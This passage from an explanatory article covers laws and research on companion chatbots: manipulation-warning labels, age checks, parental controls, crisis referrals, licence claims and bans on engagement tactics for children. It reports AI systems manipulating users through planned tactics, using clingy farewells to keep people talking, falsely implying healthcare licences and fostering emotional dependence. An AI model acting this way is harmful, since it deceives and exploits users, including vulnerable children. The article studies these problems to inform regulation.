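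The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot more than what they intended to do. They lowered trust in its good intentions by 0.84 standard deviations (SD), but willingness to act on its advice by only 0.52 SD. Many people also kept cooperating. About 40% of the messages from the labelled group contained no resistance, although some of those came before the first label. Fewer than one in 20 confronted the chatbot about its motives. Smith and colleagues warn that such an interface could become a "protective honeypot", reassuring people enough to keep them talking to a chatbot they would be better off leaving.

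This result would be hard to reproduce in a real product. The labels were accurate because the software took them from the manipulative chatbot's own plan, which listed the tactic and incentive for each reply. When two of the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, they agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model's labels matched theirs little more often than chance. A browser extension that warned people about other companies' chatbots would also have only the text to work from.

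The operator knows what instructions it gives the model, so a law could require it to disclose them. If Maya's system prompt includes "show how the Premium plan would help", students could see a notice above the chat that Maya is instructed to promote a paid plan. This disclosure would not reveal tactics the model learned in training, and a fraudster would lie, but customers of legitimate companies would get more useful information than "Maya is an AI".

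Every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative, so the results cannot show whether such labels would make people distrust an honest one. The comparison group got no warning at all, so a simple notice that the adviser had a hidden agenda might have produced much of the benefit.

### Age limits and parental controls

An operator can comply with Adam's Law either by determining each user's age or by giving everyone the protections meant for children. From 2027, another California law requires phones and computers to collect a user's age at account setup and tell apps which of four age brackets the user is in. Eichen and Leong expect chatbot apps to rely mainly on this signal. On the web, where there may be no signal, the state's proposed rules would accept facial age estimation, government identification or cryptographic proof of age, but not a user's own statement of their age.

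According to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, New York's children's law requires operators to offer several ways to check a user's age, including one that does not rely on government identification, and to delete the age data afterwards. Colorado's 2026 law also requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service.

Companies began adding safeguards before these laws took effect. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT that let parents set quiet hours, turn off memory and receive alerts about signs of acute distress. Character.AI closed open-ended chat to under-18s that November. In January 2026, OpenAI began using software to predict which users were under 18, and Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a version with parental controls.

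Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, tested OpenAI's parental controls soon after their release. He got round them in about five minutes by logging out and creating a new account on the same computer. An alert about a conversation on self-harm took about a day to reach him. After his test, OpenAI introduced age prediction, which addresses the first problem because it does not depend on the child staying logged in to a linked account.

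In November 2025, Common Sense Media and Stanford's Brainstorm lab tested how ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI responded to simulated teenagers with mental health problems. The chatbots did fairly well when a short message mentioned suicide explicitly, but they missed signs that emerged gradually over longer conversations. Age limits and parental controls would not fix this, because a chatbot can be given a user's age and still fail to detect signs of illness.

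Errors in age estimation affect adults too. If a service had a million users, 100,000 of them under 18, and its age check were right 95% of the time for both children and adults, the check would miss 5,000 children and treat 45,000 adults as children. Almost a third of those classed as under 18 would be adults, who would have to accept the limits or prove their age. A stricter check would catch more children but misclassify more adults.

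Adam's Law relies less on parents' initiative than OpenAI's first controls did. Memory across conversations and push notifications are off by default for children, with some exceptions for memory at 16 and over. Sessions are limited to one hour, and total use of one operator's chatbots to two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings, so a child whose parents never open them gets the strictest version. However, a child could still spend two hours with one company's character and another two with a rival's, because the daily limit applies to each operator separately.

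### Crisis referral

New York's companion law and SB 243 both require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a service such as a hotline. Under Adam's Law, an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm must also notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that operators will have to alert parents, but in this situation the law allows the crisis-line connection instead. The law also makes an exception if telling the parent could put the child at risk of serious harm.

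A referral helps only if the software detects the danger and the user follows the advice. Chatbots generally detect explicit statements but do worse with intermediate risk. Recommending a hotline also doesn't make the rest of the conversation safe, a central issue in the Raine family's lawsuit.

SB 243 may provide better data, because it requires operators to report each year, from July 2027, how many referrals they made. But a company's referrals could double because more users were in danger, because its software improved, or because it started sending a hotline number to anyone who mentioned sadness. The share of users who then contacted the service they were referred to would be more informative. Operators could measure this without listening to anyone's call if the chatbot offered a button that connected the user directly, as Adam's Law encourages.

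Too many referrals can also do harm. A person who wants to talk through a bad day and receives only a phone number may stop mentioning how she feels. Researchers could test different ways of making the referral. For instance, a chatbot could randomly give some users only a phone number and others the number with an offer to stay in the conversation while they call, and researchers could compare how many in each group call.

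### Licences and human supervision

Since January 2026, a California law, AB 489, has banned AI systems from implying that they hold a healthcare licence. Compliance is unusually easy to check, because an investigator can ask a few hundred therapist personas whether they are licensed and count the false answers. Reporters and consumer groups have done this on a smaller scale with personas on Instagram and Character.AI.

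Illinois went further with a 2025 law that allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy, and forbids them from letting an AI communicate therapeutically with clients or make therapeutic decisions on its own. They may still use AI for administrative work. Violations carry penalties of up to $10,000. Nevada has a similar ban. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) points out that such laws mostly address companies that claim to provide mental health care, and largely leave out general-purpose chatbots that people use for the same purpose.

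Illinois's ban protects people from bad products sold as therapy, but it may also deprive them of better ones. An operator that tests its therapy chatbot, employs clinicians to monitor it and advertises it honestly may have to leave the state, while residents can still discuss their depression with ChatGPT.

Another safeguard is review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal medical-device regulator, which can require evidence before a product goes on sale. Kwesi and colleagues report that the FDA has authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices but none for mental health. Woebot and Wysa received a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review but is not approval. General-purpose chatbots avoid FDA oversight because their makers do not claim that they treat illness. In November 2025 the FDA asked an advisory committee how it should assess mental health devices that use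 generative AI.

Adam's Law makes FDA regulation more important. It requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child unless the chatbot is designed for that purpose and regulated as a medical device. If the FDA has authorized no such product, the exception may be of little use for now.

The evidence for human supervision is encouraging but indirect. Supervisors in the Therabot and LearnLM trials found replies that needed correcting, but neither trial had an unsupervised group to show how much worse the outcomes would have been without supervision. Checking every draft also becomes expensive with millions of users, so most companies would have to rely on software to choose which conversations a person reviews. Reviewers would then miss any bad replies in conversations the software didn't select.

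### Limits on engagement tactics

Most of the disclosure rules leave an operator free to make its characters as clingy as it likes. The children's laws do not. Adam's Law requires reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from doing any of the following to a child:

- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return often
- asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going
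- expressing or simulating romantic interest
- encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support
- using excessive praise or flattery
- discouraging the child from raising a health or safety concern with a suitable adult
- telling the child to hide their use or get round parental controls

New York's law bans a dozen chatbot features, including pretending to be human and building emotional dependency. Operators face penalties of up to $25,000, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026), and a court could order them to shut down the chatbot or destroy data.

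In the audit of goodbyes, one app, Flourish, produced no manipulative farewells, which suggests that companies could obey such rules. "Please don't leave, I need you!" would be a clear violation in California if the user were a child. The most effective tactic, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", is a less clear case because it delays the user without openly discouraging a break. A regulator may have to measure the message's effect on users as well as read it.

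The EU's ban on manipulation also protects adults. To break it, an AI system has to meet four conditions:

1. It uses purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or techniques that people cannot consciously perceive.
2. The aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
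4. This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or to others.

A persona that lures someone into investing their savings in a fake trading site would meet all four conditions. A clingy goodbye might meet the first three, but the most effective one kept people for an average of only 82 extra seconds, which is too little to be significant harm. The same tactic could cause significant harm if it kept a depressed user awake every night for months, since the Act's recitals recognize that harm can accumulate. The word "purposefully" may also cause disputes when a model learned the tactic in training and nobody at the company chose it.

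A separate ban, with the same threshold of harm, covers exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. It does not mention loneliness. Because of the threshold, businesses don't have to defend every emotional appeal, but the Act leaves most process harm uncovered. Companies that break either ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

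Regulators will need companies' internal data to enforce any of these limits. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they develop characters, measure harm to children and make money from engagement. The orders do not accuse anyone of breaking the law. The companies' answers could show whether any of them tested a manipulative message and kept it because users stayed longer.

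Adam's Law also requires independent audits, with the first due by January 2029 for existing chatbots. Operators with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. This probably means that most specialist companion apps will be audited several years after the largest general-purpose chatbots. They include Character.AI, whose winning bidder offered little more than $32 million for the platform. Smaller operators must still follow the other rules or face civil penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

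### Costs to privacy, expression and access

Age checks require people to reveal something about themselves before a conversation that may be very private. A phone signal that gives only an age bracket reveals much less than a passport scan. People in distress may also be unwilling to complete extra steps. Kwesi and colleagues asked 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support to imagine services with different privacy controls. Participants saw a second proof of identity at login as protective, but it made them less willing to use the chatbot. They might act differently in practice, and the study did not test age checks.

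Being able to delete conversations or a whole account did the most to raise people's willingness to confide. Adam's Law restricts deletion in the most sensitive cases. An operator must keep the relevant records for at least three years, and may not delete the account, after it has responded to an imminent threat of self-harm or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. The records could help a family find out what happened, but teenagers might not confide if they learn that what they say will be kept and that a parent may hear of it. Being able to delete data does not always make users safer either, because a sense of control may encourage them to reveal more.

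Free expression is a stronger objection to rules about what a character may write than to rules about notices. Adam's Law makes no general exception for fiction. If a 16-year-old writes an adventure with Captain Reyes, and the captain admits that he is afraid of the storm, the chatbot has arguably claimed to have an emotion. A sensible regulator would not pursue this, but a cautious company might make its characters dull or ban teenagers. Kandi Parsons, a lawyer quoted in *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children’s Online Safety Bills Into Law* (Hutchinson, 2026), expects legal challenges if states pass stricter AI laws that come close to infringing the First Amendment. Courts have not yet settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech.

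In 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a different children's bill, warning that its restrictions were broad enough to keep minors from using chatbots altogether. As first introduced, the bill would have banned "emotionally manipulative" chatbots for children, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025), though the final version was narrower. Eleven months after the veto, Newsom signed Adam's Law. OpenAI supported the law, and Lecher quotes the company as saying that it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools". Parsons suggests a commercial reason for such support: companies that already pay for safety controls want their competitors to bear the same cost.

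The law nevertheless makes it easier to exclude children than to serve them safely. An operator that excludes them must check ages and publish how it does so, but it avoids the risk assessments, parental controls and limits on conversation. Exclusion may be right for a romantic companion app, but it could also deprive a 15-year-old of a chatbot that helps her work out how to tell her mother she is being bullied, and she may then turn to an app that ignores the law.
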